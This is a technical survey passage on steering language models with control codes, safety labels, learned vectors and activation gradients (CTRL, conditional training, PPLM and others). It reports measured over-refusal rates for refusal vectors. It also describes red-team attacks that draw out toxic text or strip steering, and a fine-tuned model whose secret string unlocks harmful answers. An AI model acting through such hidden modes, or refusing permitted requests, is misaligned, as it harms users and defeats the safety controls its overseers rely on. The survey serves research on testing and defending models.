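Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, avoided that risk by supplying the attributes again at every word. Their LSTM generates sentences for film reviews. Each of six attributes has a vector of 20 numbers, and at each step the model attaches all six vectors to the vector of the preceding word. Two attributes concern content (sentiment and theme) and four concern style (length, personal voice, heavy use of adjectives, and whether the writing sounds like a professional critic's).

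The sentiment and professional status labels for the 2.8 million training sentences came from the review site's own data, and simple rules supplied the rest, so no one had to label sentences by hand. For example, a sentence counted as personal if it contained "I" or "my", and its theme depended on lists of words such as "script" or "actress".

The model followed these rules closely. All the sentences generated as personal contained one of the two pronouns, and between 92% and 99.9% had the requested theme, depending on the theme. But the test applied the same rules that had produced the labels, so it measured whether the model had learned the rules, which is easier than learning what makes writing personal. Scores were lower when people judged the sentences. Given one positive and one negative sentence, annotators picked the positive one as more favourable in 86.3% of pairs, and they identified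 the "professional" sentence in 72.1%.

To test whether the model could combine attributes it had not seen together, the researchers removed all 75,421 personal sentences about the plot from the training data and trained it again. When asked for that combination, the retrained model always produced personal sentences, and 82.4% of its sentences were about the plot, compared with 97.8% for the model that had seen such sentences. This suggests that the model had learned the two attributes largely independently. That is an advantage over training a separate model for each combination, because each combination has limited training data.

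### How CTRL learns its codes

CTRL, released by the software company Salesforce in 2019, applied the idea to a general language model with 1.63 billion parameters and 140 GB of text. It learns the distribution of text given a code $c$, and its training loss differs from the ordinary one only in that $c$ appears in every prediction:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{i} \log p_\theta\big(x_i^{k} \mid x_{<i}^{k}, c^{k}\big)$$

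Here $k$ indexes the training sequences. This method models $p(x \mid a)$ directly, so generation requires no attribute model or approximation. But it only works for attributes already marked in the training data.

Keskar and colleagues based their codes on how the data were already organised. English Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books and Amazon reviews each got a code, as did 45 sections of the discussion site Reddit. "Horror", for example, stands for a section of scary stories, and "Legal" for one where people ask for legal advice.

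The training text is split into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens, each beginning with a domain code. Other codes appear within the text where they apply, often at the start of a document. A review is preceded by its star rating, a Reddit post has markers for its title and body, and a web page is preceded by its address. A sequence from the middle of a long web page therefore begins with the domain code "Links" but may not contain the page's address.

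The transformer treats the code like any other token, so the code steers later text through the keys and values stored for it. PPLM later changed stored keys and values directly, whereas CTRL relies on what it learned in training.

### What the codes can do

The same prompt continues differently under different codes:

| Code | Prompt | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | A knife | "handle pulled through the open hole in the front" |
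| Reviews | A knife | "is a tool and this one does the job well" |
| Relationships | My neighbor is | "a jerk and I don't know what to do" |
| Legal | My neighbor is | "threatening to sue me for not letting him use my pool" |

Users can also combine codes. Without any other text as a prompt, "Reviews" followed by a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and "Reviews" with a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case.

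Web addresses give finer control, because they often contain a site, a date and a few words about the subject. The address doesn't have to exist. Given an invented CNN address with a date in September 2014 and the words "us president meets british pm", CTRL wrote about Barack Obama and David Cameron. When the date was changed to 2018, it wrote about Donald Trump and Theresa May, and for September 2007 it wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair, although Blair had left office that June. With the words "star spotted" in the address, CTRL wrote an astronomy story for CNN and a story about a sighting of Winona Ryder for an entertainment site.

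Some codes specify a task. After "Questions" and a question marked "Q:", CTRL writes an answer. After "Translation" and an English sentence, it writes a French translation. When a prompt combined "Diet", the code for a subreddit on low-carbohydrate eating, with the English and German markers from the translation data, CTRL wrote alternating English and German sentences about losing weight.

These are samples, and the CTRL paper gives no figures for how often a code has the intended effect. Others measured that later.

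CTRL's samples also depend on a new decoding rule, penalised sampling. The program divides the score of every token already in the text by about 1.2, then nearly always takes the most probable token, which suits factual questions. A repeated token with a score of 6 drops to 5, so any new token scoring above 5 ranks higher. The rule fails when scores are negative, because dividing −6 by 1.2 gives −5 and makes repetition more likely. Krause and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the scores so that the highest was always 10 before applying the penalty.

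### Finding the source a text resembles

Because every training sequence has a domain code, CTRL can also work in reverse. Given a text, one can run the model once under each code, note how probable the text is each time, and apply Bayes' rule:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(x \mid c')\,p(c')}$$

The prior $p(c)$ is the probability assigned to each source before looking at the text. Suppose there are only three sources and the text is a sentence about cutting carbohydrates. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

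| Code | Probability of the sentence | Share of training data | Result with equal priors | Result with priors by data share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | $8 \times 10^{-12}$ | 3% | 64% | 30% |
| Diet | $4 \times 10^{-12}$ | 2% | 32% | 10% |
| Wikipedia | $0.5 \times 10^{-12}$ | 95% | 4% | 60% |

With equal priors, the codes are ranked only by how well they predict the sentence, and Fitness comes first. If the priors are based on the amount of training data, Wikipedia comes first because of its size, even though it predicts the sentence worst. Keskar and colleagues found that these priors favoured large sources too heavily, so they gave every domain code the same prior.

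In the paper's test, the sentence "Carbs are your enemy when you want to get lean" matched Reddit's fitness section best, followed by its sections on weight loss and low-carbohydrate diets. Other results were less stable. "Global warming is a lie." matched a section for unpopular opinions and one for conspiracy theories, but removing the full stop changed the best match to a section where people ask for simple explanations.

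The method identifies which kind of source a text resembles, but it cannot find the specific document from which the model learned a phrase. It also does not measure whether a text is true. Competing claims often appear in the same discussions, so the method can attribute contradictory statements to the same sources. The calculation proved more useful for generation, when Krause and colleagues applied it to each candidate next token to guide a second model.

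### New codes and new combinations

Adding a new code to a trained model requires further training on text labeled with that code. Without this training, users can only combine the codes the model already has.

Krause and colleagues tried three codes that were not used in CTRL's training, "History", "Space" and "Education", each with the opening "In a shocking finding". The "History" text began with the human body and ended in long runs of "Eat" and "ha". The "Education" text began with childhood obesity and moved on to an atheist describing a religious family. Only the "Space" text started on its subject. Three samples are weak evidence, but the results are what one would expect, because CTRL was trained on these words as parts of sentences and not as labels.

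These models could handle new combinations of familiar labels. The invented web addresses worked because their sites, date formats and subject words had all appeared in real addresses. Ficler and Goldberg's unseen combination was also made of two attributes that had appeared separately in training.

### Sentiment codes on book text

Most of CTRL's codes name the source of the training text. "Horror" controls mood only because the text under that code came from a particular group of people who write scary stories, so the output also has their habits and formatting. Star ratings come closer to naming an attribute of the text, but CTRL learned them almost entirely from Amazon reviews, so it is unclear whether they control sentiment in other kinds of text.

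Krause and colleagues tested this with 50 openings of book chapters, each at least 150 characters long. They placed the code for a five-star or a one-star review before each opening and let CTRL continue. Two annotators rated every text from 1 to 5 for positivity and for resemblance to a book, and noted whether it looked like an Amazon review. GPT2-XL, a model of similar size, continued the same openings without any control.

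| Model | Positivity | Resemblance to a book | Looks like an Amazon review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, five-star code | 2.86 | 3.81 | 29% |
| CTRL, one-star code | 2.90 | 3.64 | 32% |
| GPT2-XL, no control | 3.18 | 4.18 | 8% |

The two codes produced almost the same positivity, with the five-star code scoring 0.04 lower. With 50 texts per setting, a gap that small doesn't indicate a reversal, but a strong effect would have shown. The codes did change the kind of text. After one science-fiction opening, the one-star code led to a story about a crashed spaceship, which turned into a reader's review calling the book depressing and then into two ratings of 4.0. The researchers also combined the books code with a rating, a pairing missing from the training data. The positive and negative versions were often identical for several sentences, and the rating had no noticeable effect on tone.

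The comparison appeared in a paper proposing a rival method, which is usually a reason for caution. There is less reason here because Keskar, McCann and Socher worked on both that paper and the CTRL paper, so they knew how to use CTRL.

The problem also appeared in a smaller GPT-2, which the same team fine-tuned on film reviews with a positive or negative code before each one. On the book openings, the codes controlled sentiment, with positivity averaging 3.13 for the positive code and 2.50 for the negative one. But 55% of the positive texts and 63% of the negative ones looked like film reviews. When all the labeled examples of an attribute come from one source, nothing in training teaches the model to separate the attribute from the source. Ficler and Goldberg's model avoided this problem because it wrote only film reviews.

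### Bias under different codes

If codes select sources, choosing a calmer source might make the text less hostile. Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) supply some evidence in *BOLD*. They collected 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia about people of different professions, genders, races, religions and political ideologies, and had several models complete them. They ran CTRL with the codes "Wikipedia", "Opinion" (a Reddit section where people invite others to change their view) and "Thoughts" (another for passing observations).

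One of their measures is regard, a classifier's estimate of whether a text portrays the person or group in it positively or negatively. Another compares how many texts about professions contain male language with how many contain female language.

| | Wikipedia code | Thoughts code | Opinion code | GPT-2 | Real Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative regard, African Americans | 25.0% | 32.0% | 34.1% | 30.6% | 13.8% |
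| Negative regard, European Americans | 25.1% | 31.8% | 33.2% | 30.3% | 12.5% |
| Male texts per female text, professions | 2.94 | 2.15 | 1.85 | 3.18 | 2.29 |

The Wikipedia code produced less negative text about both groups than the two Reddit codes. But under each code, the groups differed by less than one percentage point, so the code mainly changed the general tone. On gender, however, the Wikipedia code produced the most male-dominated text of the three. Dhamala and colleagues conclude that the two Reddit codes and GPT-2 produced more polarised text overall, and suggest that the training sources explain this.

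The openings came from Wikipedia, which gave the Wikipedia code an advantage. They also rarely led to abusive text. The toxicity classifier flagged under 0.5% of all texts, too few to show whether a code prevents toxic writing.

### Harmful text and the release

Krause and colleagues argue that CTRL is less useful for controlling what a model should not write. CTRL has codes for jokes, running and personal finance, but none that separates abusive from harmless text within a source. A user can therefore ask for Wikipedia's style, which makes some insults less likely, but cannot ask for a Reddit discussion without insults.

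Salesforce addressed misuse through the terms and process of the release. It published the full model, which was then the largest language model available to the public. Keskar and colleagues argued that voluntary moratoriums by researchers had a poor record with technologies that have both good and harmful uses. Before the release, they worked through scenarios of malicious use and asked experts at the Partnership on AI, an organisation that works on responsible AI practices, to review the plan. The download came with a code of conduct, which they acknowledged had no legal force, and an email address where users could report how they were using the model. Later researchers added labels for preference or harm to the training data.

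## Preference and safety labels in training data after CTRL

CTRL's codes mostly name the source of a text. From 2022, researchers used the same position for a judgement of the text, such as a label marking it as toxic or harmless. In this method, called conditional training, a model learns from labelled text and then generates text under the wanted label. The loss is the same as CTRL's, but a classifier or another program now assigns the labels, so an insult and a polite reply in the same Reddit thread can get different labels, which was not possible with CTRL's codes. Researchers also began to label single sentences as well as whole documents, and to test whether an attacker could undo the labels' effect.

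### Sorting a model's own text by score

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, labelled text that the model had written itself. They had a version of GPT-2 continue 85,000 prompts and scored each continuation with the Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. A program sorted the continuations into five equal groups by score, and put a token naming the group before each prompt. The model then learned from all five groups, with a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2, $p_0$:

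$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the continuation and $r_k$ the token for group $k$. In the next round the model writes new continuations given the token for the best group, and the program adds them to the pool and sorts it again. The groups are relative, so the standard for the best group rises as the model improves.

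Lu and colleagues tested the model on harmless prompts, with 25 continuations of each. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, and the retrained model did so for 3.5%. The figure for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, was 4.4%. The Perspective API scored toxicity in both training and testing, which favours any method that optimises for its scores. However, human judges also found an improvement, rating the retrained model's text as less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and as more toxic in 7%.

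Training on the best group alone reduced the toxic share further, to 1.4% on the validation prompts, but made the writing less varied. The proportion of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43, probably because the model overfitted to a narrow set of texts. The worse groups were evidently useful as examples of language, as long as labels distinguished them from the best group.

Lu and colleagues name control codes as one of three inspirations for Quark and include CTRL in their tests. When the goal was to continue a negative prompt positively, CTRL succeeded 18.9% of the time and Quark 46.6%. They also point out that a developer can delete the vectors for the tokens that label the worst groups of text before releasing a model, so that users cannot use those labels to request toxic text.

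### Good and bad sentences from the start of training

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) moved the labels from fine-tuning to pretraining. Large models forget little of what they have learned, so fine-tuning has to override behavior they already have. Deleting all the undesirable text before pretraining makes the model less capable. Korbak and colleagues therefore kept the text and labeled it, citing both CTRL and Ficler and Goldberg's film-review model for the method.

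They chose three tasks, each with a program that scores text automatically:

- To avoid toxic language, a classifier called Detoxify estimates how likely each sentence is to be toxic.
- To avoid leaking personal information, a detector called Scrubadub looks for names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details.
- To write Python code in the standard PEP8 style, a checker counts style violations in each line.

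The "human preferences" of the title are thus the verdicts of three programs, and nobody rated the training text by hand.

A program splits every document into segments $x^i$, which are sentences or lines of code. If a segment's score $R(x^i)$ reaches a threshold, the program places the label "good" before it, and otherwise the label "bad". For personal information the threshold was zero, so one detected name was enough to make a sentence bad. The model learns to predict the whole sequence, labels included:

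$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots)$$

where $c^i$ is the label of segment $i$ and $\pi_\theta$ the model. Take a comment that reads "Thanks for the link. You are an idiot. The second chart is wrong." Its sentences get the labels good, bad and good. A single label for the comment would either excuse the insult or condemn two harmless sentences, and Korbak and colleagues found that labels on segments worked substantially better than labels on documents. To generate prose, a program places "good" at the start and then sets the probability of both labels to zero, so that the model writes ordinary text.

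They compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores, and with ordinary pretraining. They trained every model from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, using the smallest GPT-2 architecture, which has 124 million parameters. The last two columns give the models' average results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after fine-tuning on each test.

| Objective | Treatment of a bad segment | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
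|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Learned like any other | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Learned under the label "bad" | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Dropped if its whole document scores badly on average | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Its tokens made less probable | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Given less weight, in proportion to $\exp(R/\beta)$ | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weighted by how far its score differs from a learned estimate | 66.0 | 72.7 |

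Conditional training cut the average toxicity of the model's samples from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Unlikelihood training also reduced toxicity well but did little on the other tasks, and the two regression methods improved scores only slightly on any task. Filtering was the strongest alternative. It beat conditional training on code style, but on the personal information and code style tasks it moved the model further from GPT-3, measured by KL divergence, than any other method did. Korbak and colleagues used this divergence as a rough measure of lost ability. Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both score and divergence in any of the three tasks. On HumanEval, a test of programming problems, filtering and both regression methods matched or beat it.

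Labels also worked better when they were introduced earlier in training. On personal information, a model trained on labelled text throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better). A model trained with labels only in the second half scored 0.0018, and one trained with them only in the last tenth scored 0.0023.

These results come from samples generated without a prompt. To see what a hostile user could do, the team had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, write prompts meant to draw out the unwanted content. Over ten rounds, it received the more successful prompts as examples for writing new ones. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the most effective one against the conditional model. On personal information, the conditional model did far better on average, but its worst prompt, a list of email addresses, scored 0.058,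 against 0.036 for the worst prompt found for the ordinary model. For every method that used the scores, the averages were still rising after the tenth round, so an attacker who continued for more rounds would have reached higher scores.

In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) treats conditional training as one way to condition a model on evidence about what people want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fine-tunes a model to raise a learned score, is another.

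### Labels in larger models

Google used toxicity control tokens in PaLM 2, its 2023 language model. Korbak and colleagues cite the model as follow-up work that got good results with tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. According to *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open training corpus, Google identified toxic text with the Perspective API but did not disclose the threshold or whether it scored sentences or documents. Without those details, nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment from Google's report.

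SteerLM, also from 2023, brought graded labels to the fine-tuning of chat assistants. According to *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), one model learns from human ratings to score answers for attributes such as quality, humour and helpfulness. That model then scores existing conversations, and a second model learns to write each answer given that answer's scores. A user can then ask for an answer with, for example, high helpfulness and little humour. *HelpSteer* (2023) uses a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters to assign the scores and trains one with 70 billion on them.

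This training does not check that a new answer has the scores the user asked for. *HelpSteer2* (2024) addresses this with a revision, SteerLM 2.0. The trained model writes several answers to a prompt, and a loss based on KL divergence moves it towards $P(y \mid a, x)$, the distribution of answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ with attributes $a$. SteerLM 2.0 uses Bayes' rule to derive this target from a reward model's estimate of $P(a \mid x, y)$. The same step works for any attribute, and here it corrects a model that had already trained on labels.

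### Web addresses and warning tags

Source labels returned in 2025, at first to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts each training document's web address before its text, much as in CTRL, then omits the addresses near the end of training so that the finished model works without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster. Prompting the model with a suitable address also improved its test results and reduced harmful output. The paper doesn't explain the mechanism or examine whether the effect persists after later fine-tuning.

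In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) extended the work of Korbak and colleagues to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but during generation the model predicts the label instead of receiving it before the prompt. A program scores the training text and inserts a warning tag at 5% of the positions in unsafe passages. Safe text never contains the tag. For each candidate text, a search procedure checks the probability that the model would write the tag next. It discards the half of the candidates where that probability is highest and keeps the most fluent of the rest. The model thus serves as its own attribute model, estimating from the text so far whether harmful text is likely to follow.

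The tags were part of a larger set of changes to the data. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned each model for safety and then on school mathematics, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. With ordinary pretraining data, 38.8% succeeded. Using only the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%, perhaps because a model trained without harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. Rewriting unsafe pages in an educational style and adding examples of refusals and moral lessons lowered the rate to 20.0%, and adding the tags as well lowered it to about 8%.

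When the tags appeared only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining, the rate was about 30%. This agrees with the earlier finding that labels work better when training includes them from the start. But the model with standard pretraining also seems not to have been trained on the rewritten pages, the refusals and the moral lessons, so the 22-point gap probably overstates the effect of the tags' timing.

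### Switching between safety rules

A label can also let one model follow several policies. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) had Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B write three answers to each of about 11,000 risky English prompts: a safe and constructive one, a harmful one and a refusal. They then fine-tuned the model on all three, with a different random string in the system prompt for each kind of answer. They again used the conditional loss, and the paper cites CTRL as an earlier way of controlling attributes.

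When given the matching string, the model produced constructive answers 95.8% of the time, refusals 88.6% of the time, and harmful answers 67.8% of the time. The last figure is lower partly because some test prompts were harmless and gave little opportunity for a harmful answer. Si and colleagues include the harmful mode so that a company can generate attacks for its own safety tests. The finished model therefore contains a password for harmful behaviour, whereas Lu and colleagues suggested deleting such labels before release. The company protects the strings by keeping them secret on its server. In a version trained on English and Chinese policies together, a wrong string lowered the English safety score from 97.5 to 90.8 out of 100, still well above the original Qwen3-8B's 78.3. The tests do not cover an attacker who has obtained the right string, or who has the weights and searches for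 it.

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) freezes the model's weights and trains only the labels. Each label is a few vectors placed before the user's request, and it makes the model refuse one category of request: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror or sex. An app for children could switch on all five, for example, and a wine shop could leave alcohol off. For requests in an active category, training adjusts the vectors to make a fixed refusal more likely. For other requests, it penalises the KL divergence between the model's answers with and without the vectors. Training also includes combinations of categories, because vectors trained separately tend to weaken each other's effects.

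Five vectors per category were enough for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often the model refused requests it should have refused, and how often it refused requests outside the active categories.

| Method | One category active: correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Four categories active: correct refusals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 76.7% | 10.2% | 44.5% | 13.9% |
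| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 7.3% | 98.9% | 6.1% |
| Learned vectors | 99.8% | 4.3% | 100.0% | 1.8% |

The test set had only 600 requests, written by a language model and then filtered. Nobody tried to break the rules with adversarial prompts. Peng and colleagues cite neither CTRL nor the 2023 pretraining study. Their method uses the same conditional loss as CTRL, but trains the label to fit a finished model instead of training the model to follow a label.

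### A control channel that the text cannot change

In all these methods except the warning tag, the label is in the same sequence of tokens or vectors as the prompt, where later text can weaken its effect. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) aim to separate the label from the prompt. They describe their work as following CTRL, the good and bad labels of Korbak and colleagues, and the 2025 work with web addresses.

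Their argument starts with a model that has no labels. Suppose its training data mix Wikipedia and Reddit. The model has to infer which of the two it is continuing. With $t$ for the text so far and $w$ for the next token, its prediction is a weighted average:

$$p(w \mid t) = p(\text{Wikipedia} \mid t)\,p(w \mid t, \text{Wikipedia}) + p(\text{Reddit} \mid t)\,p(w \mid t, \text{Reddit})$$

The weights, $p(\text{Wikipedia} \mid t)$ and $p(\text{Reddit} \mid t)$, depend only on the context, so whoever writes the context can shift them. In a hypothetical example, an insult has a probability of 0.001 as the next token in Wikipedia text and 0.05 in Reddit text. If $p(\text{Wikipedia} \mid t)$ is 0.9, the insult's overall probability is 0.0059. If an attacker adds a few sentences in the style of Reddit and lowers $p(\text{Wikipedia} \mid t)$ to 0.2, the insult becomes almost seven times as likely,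 at 0.0402. A model that receives "Wikipedia" as an input doesn't have to infer the source, so the insult's probability in this example is 0.001. The attacker can no longer shift the weights, but can still influence the output because $p(w \mid t, \text{Wikipedia})$ also depends on the context.

Castillo and colleagues trained a model called Mancelle-3B on this principle. Its encoder reads the control signals, and its decoder attends to the encoder's output while writing the text. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so the prompt cannot alter how the encoder represents the signals.

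The signals describe the content of the coming passage. The team derived them using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 65,536 features from Google's Gemma 3. The team used a language model to help discard unclear features, and a program grouped the rest by meaning and selected 844 units, each with a description in words. For each training passage of about 256 tokens, the encoder receives some units that are active in the passage and some that are not. The team also spliced documents together, which makes the preceding text less useful for predicting what follows and the signals more useful.

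An ordinary user doesn't want to fill in 844 settings, so the model also learns to predict the units of the next passage and feeds these predictions to its encoder. Steering mixes a chosen vector of units into these predictions. The vector can be the difference between the mean units of example texts with and without a concept, or a small trained network can produce it from only a sentence describing the concept.

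In the tests, a language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of a concept, and an attacker tried to remove the concept by adding text to the end of the request. The first attacker, a language model, proposed up to eight additions per concept. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score when steered by example texts and 88% when steered by a description. Two stronger models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, were given the concept as an instruction in the prompt and kept 26% and 19% of theirs.

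Those two had no special training for this task. Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, is a closer comparison because the team fine-tuned it on the same steered conversations, with the concept given either in a written instruction or in a SteerLM-style list of units. The table also includes two more attacks. One uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write the additions. The other uses gradients to optimise four input vectors that need not match any real token.

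| Model and steering | Concept score kept, proposed text | Concepts broken, trained attacker | Concept score kept, optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, example texts | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Mancelle-3B, description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on instructions | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on lists of units | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

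Fine-tuning on instructions steered more strongly than the control channel before any attack and did almost as well against the weakest attack, but the channel did better against more capable attackers. Results from two smaller models support this. Both had about 400 million parameters and used the same data, but only one had the channel. After the attacks, the model with the channel still scored 1.25 to 1.50 out of 2 for the concept, while the other scored at most 0.83. All of these tests measure whether a concept survives in a reply, not whether the model refuses harmful requests, so the benefit for safety is still an inference.

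Mancelle-3B is also weaker than its rivals. It scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen2.5-3B. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap between their model and Pythia to training on the same 54 billion tokens almost ten times. They repeated the data because labelling takes a lot of compute. Labelling those tokens used 5% to 10% of the computing budget, and labelling enough text to avoid repetition would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining.

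The channel protects only against attacks through the input. An attacker with access to the model's internals might manipulate its predictions of the next passage's units. Adding a vector directly to the decoder's activations weakened the steering about as much as it weakened other methods.

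## Plug-and-play models: steering activations with a classifier's gradient

Control codes and safety labels work only in a model that has trained on them, but the plug-and-play language model (PPLM) of Dathathri and colleagues steers a finished model without changing its weights. It changes the model's activations during generation, in a direction given by the gradient of a small attribute model. The 2019 experiments used GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. The method is called plug-and-play because a user can swap in a different attribute model and keep the same language model.

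In the same year, Wang and colleagues used gradients to edit the single latent code that an autoencoder produces from a whole sentence. GPT-2 has no such code and generates a sentence one token at a time, so PPLM repeats its gradient edit at every token.

### The loop at each token

The edit acts on the keys and values that the attention layers store for earlier tokens, written $H_t$. To produce one new token, the program goes through these steps:

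1. It runs the model forward to get the ordinary next-token distribution $p_{t+1}$.
2. The attribute model scores how likely the text is to have attribute $a$.
3. A backward pass through the transformer yields the gradient, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each stored number.
4. The program moves the keys and values a little way along the gradient, then repeats the first three steps from the new position. It makes 3 to 10 such updates.
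5. It runs the model forward once more with the changed keys and values, which gives a new distribution $\tilde p_{t+1}$.
6. It samples a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

With $g$ for the gradient of the attribute score $\log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)$, each update is

$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|^{\gamma}}$$

Here $\Delta H_t$ is the total change so far, which starts at zero, and $\alpha$ is the step size, which sets the steering strength. The denominator rescales the gradient separately for each layer. Every step has length $\alpha$ regardless of the gradient's size when $\gamma = 1$, and there is no rescaling when $\gamma = 0$.

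The words already written stay the same, but the model now processes them as if they were, for example, slightly more cheerful or more about science. Dathathri and colleagues describe the updates as gradual reinterpretations of the past.

### Keeping the text fluent

PPLM has two safeguards against text that satisfies the classifier but reads unnaturally. The first is the KL penalty, which changes the quantity that the updates try to raise:

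$$\log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t) - \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p_{t+1}\,\|\,p_{t+1}\big)$$

A weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$ of 0.01 worked well for most tasks.

The second safeguard applies after the updates. The program samples from a weighted geometric mean of the new and old distributions,

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{\beta}\;\tilde p_{t+1}^{\;\gamma_{\mathrm{gm}}}\;p_{t+1}^{\;1-\gamma_{\mathrm{gm}}}$$

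where $\beta$ rescales the result to sum to one and $\gamma_{\mathrm{gm}}$ lies between 0.8 and 0.95. With a value of 0.9, a token that the updates made 1,000 times as likely ends up about 500 times as likely, before rescaling. This is a mild correction, and most of the steering survives it.

### Word lists and one-layer classifiers

The simplest attribute model is a list of words about a topic. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to those words as the next token:

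$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_{w \in \text{list}} p_{t+1}(w)$$

Steering with a word list needs no training, and the team wrote lists for seven topics, including religion, space and the military. A passage about space should contain the word "orbit" once but not in every position, so the team made the updates smaller when a listed word was unlikely to fit. They also restricted the changes to the five most recent tokens, which made the text more fluent. Updates that were too strong still caused repetition. One continuation of "The pizza" under the space list describes a restaurant with "space for an outdoor space space". Switching the updates off after 20 tokens reduced the repetition.

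Sentiment is harder to capture in a word list, so the team trained a classifier for it. The classifier is a single layer with about 1,000 weights per attribute, and its input is the average of GPT-2's final activations over the text. Scoring a possible next token requires the activations that would follow from it, but the program hasn't chosen a token yet, and choosing one would block the gradient. The program therefore feeds GPT-2 a blend of word vectors, like the "soft words" of Hu and colleagues, and applies the classifier to the resulting activations. Because this extends the text by only one token, the classifier never estimates how the passage will end.

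### One update on a four-word vocabulary

Suppose a model has written "The lecture was about" and the next word can only be "physics", "atoms", "soup" or "cards". The science list contains just "physics". For simplicity, let a single number $d$, starting at zero, represent the change to all the stored keys and values. Raising $d$ by 1 raises the score of "physics" by 2 and that of "atoms" by 1.5, lowers that of "soup" by 1, and doesn't change that of "cards". The scores of "physics" and "atoms" rise together because the two words occur in similar texts, so a trained model represents them similarly.

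The gradient of $\log p(\text{physics})$ is the word's own sensitivity minus the average sensitivity, weighted by the starting probabilities in the table below:

$$2 - \big(0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1.5 - 0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0\big) = 2.15$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and no rescaling, $d$ moves to 0.43. The KL penalty has no effect on this first update because the two distributions are still identical. In the second update, it opposes the classifier's gradient, but with a weight of 0.01 its contribution is 0.006, compared with 1.59 from the classifier.

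| | physics | atoms | soup | cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After one update | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| After the geometric mean | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Weighted decoding | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The last row shows a simpler method, weighted decoding, which multiplies the probability of every listed word by 11 and rescales. It raises the probability of "physics" much more than the activation update does, but halves that of "atoms". The activation update raises both, although "atoms" isn't on the list. Similarly, in a real sample about science, GPT-2 wrote the unlisted words "question" and "philosophers" before its first listed word, "laws".

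### Results on GPT-2

To find out which part of PPLM mattered, Dathathri and colleagues tested the updates with and without reranking. Reranking means generating several texts, discarding the repetitive ones and keeping the one the attribute model scores highest. Annotators compared texts in pairs, could answer "both" or "neither", and rated fluency from 1 to 5. Each variant had 420 texts for topic and 90 for sentiment.

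| Variant | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Updated activations only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Reranking hardly helped with topics because it can only choose among texts the base model produces, and GPT-2 seldom writes about religion unprompted. GPT-2 writes negative text fairly often, so reranking had negative samples to choose from. Combining reranking with the updates raised sentiment accuracy by more than reranking did alone.

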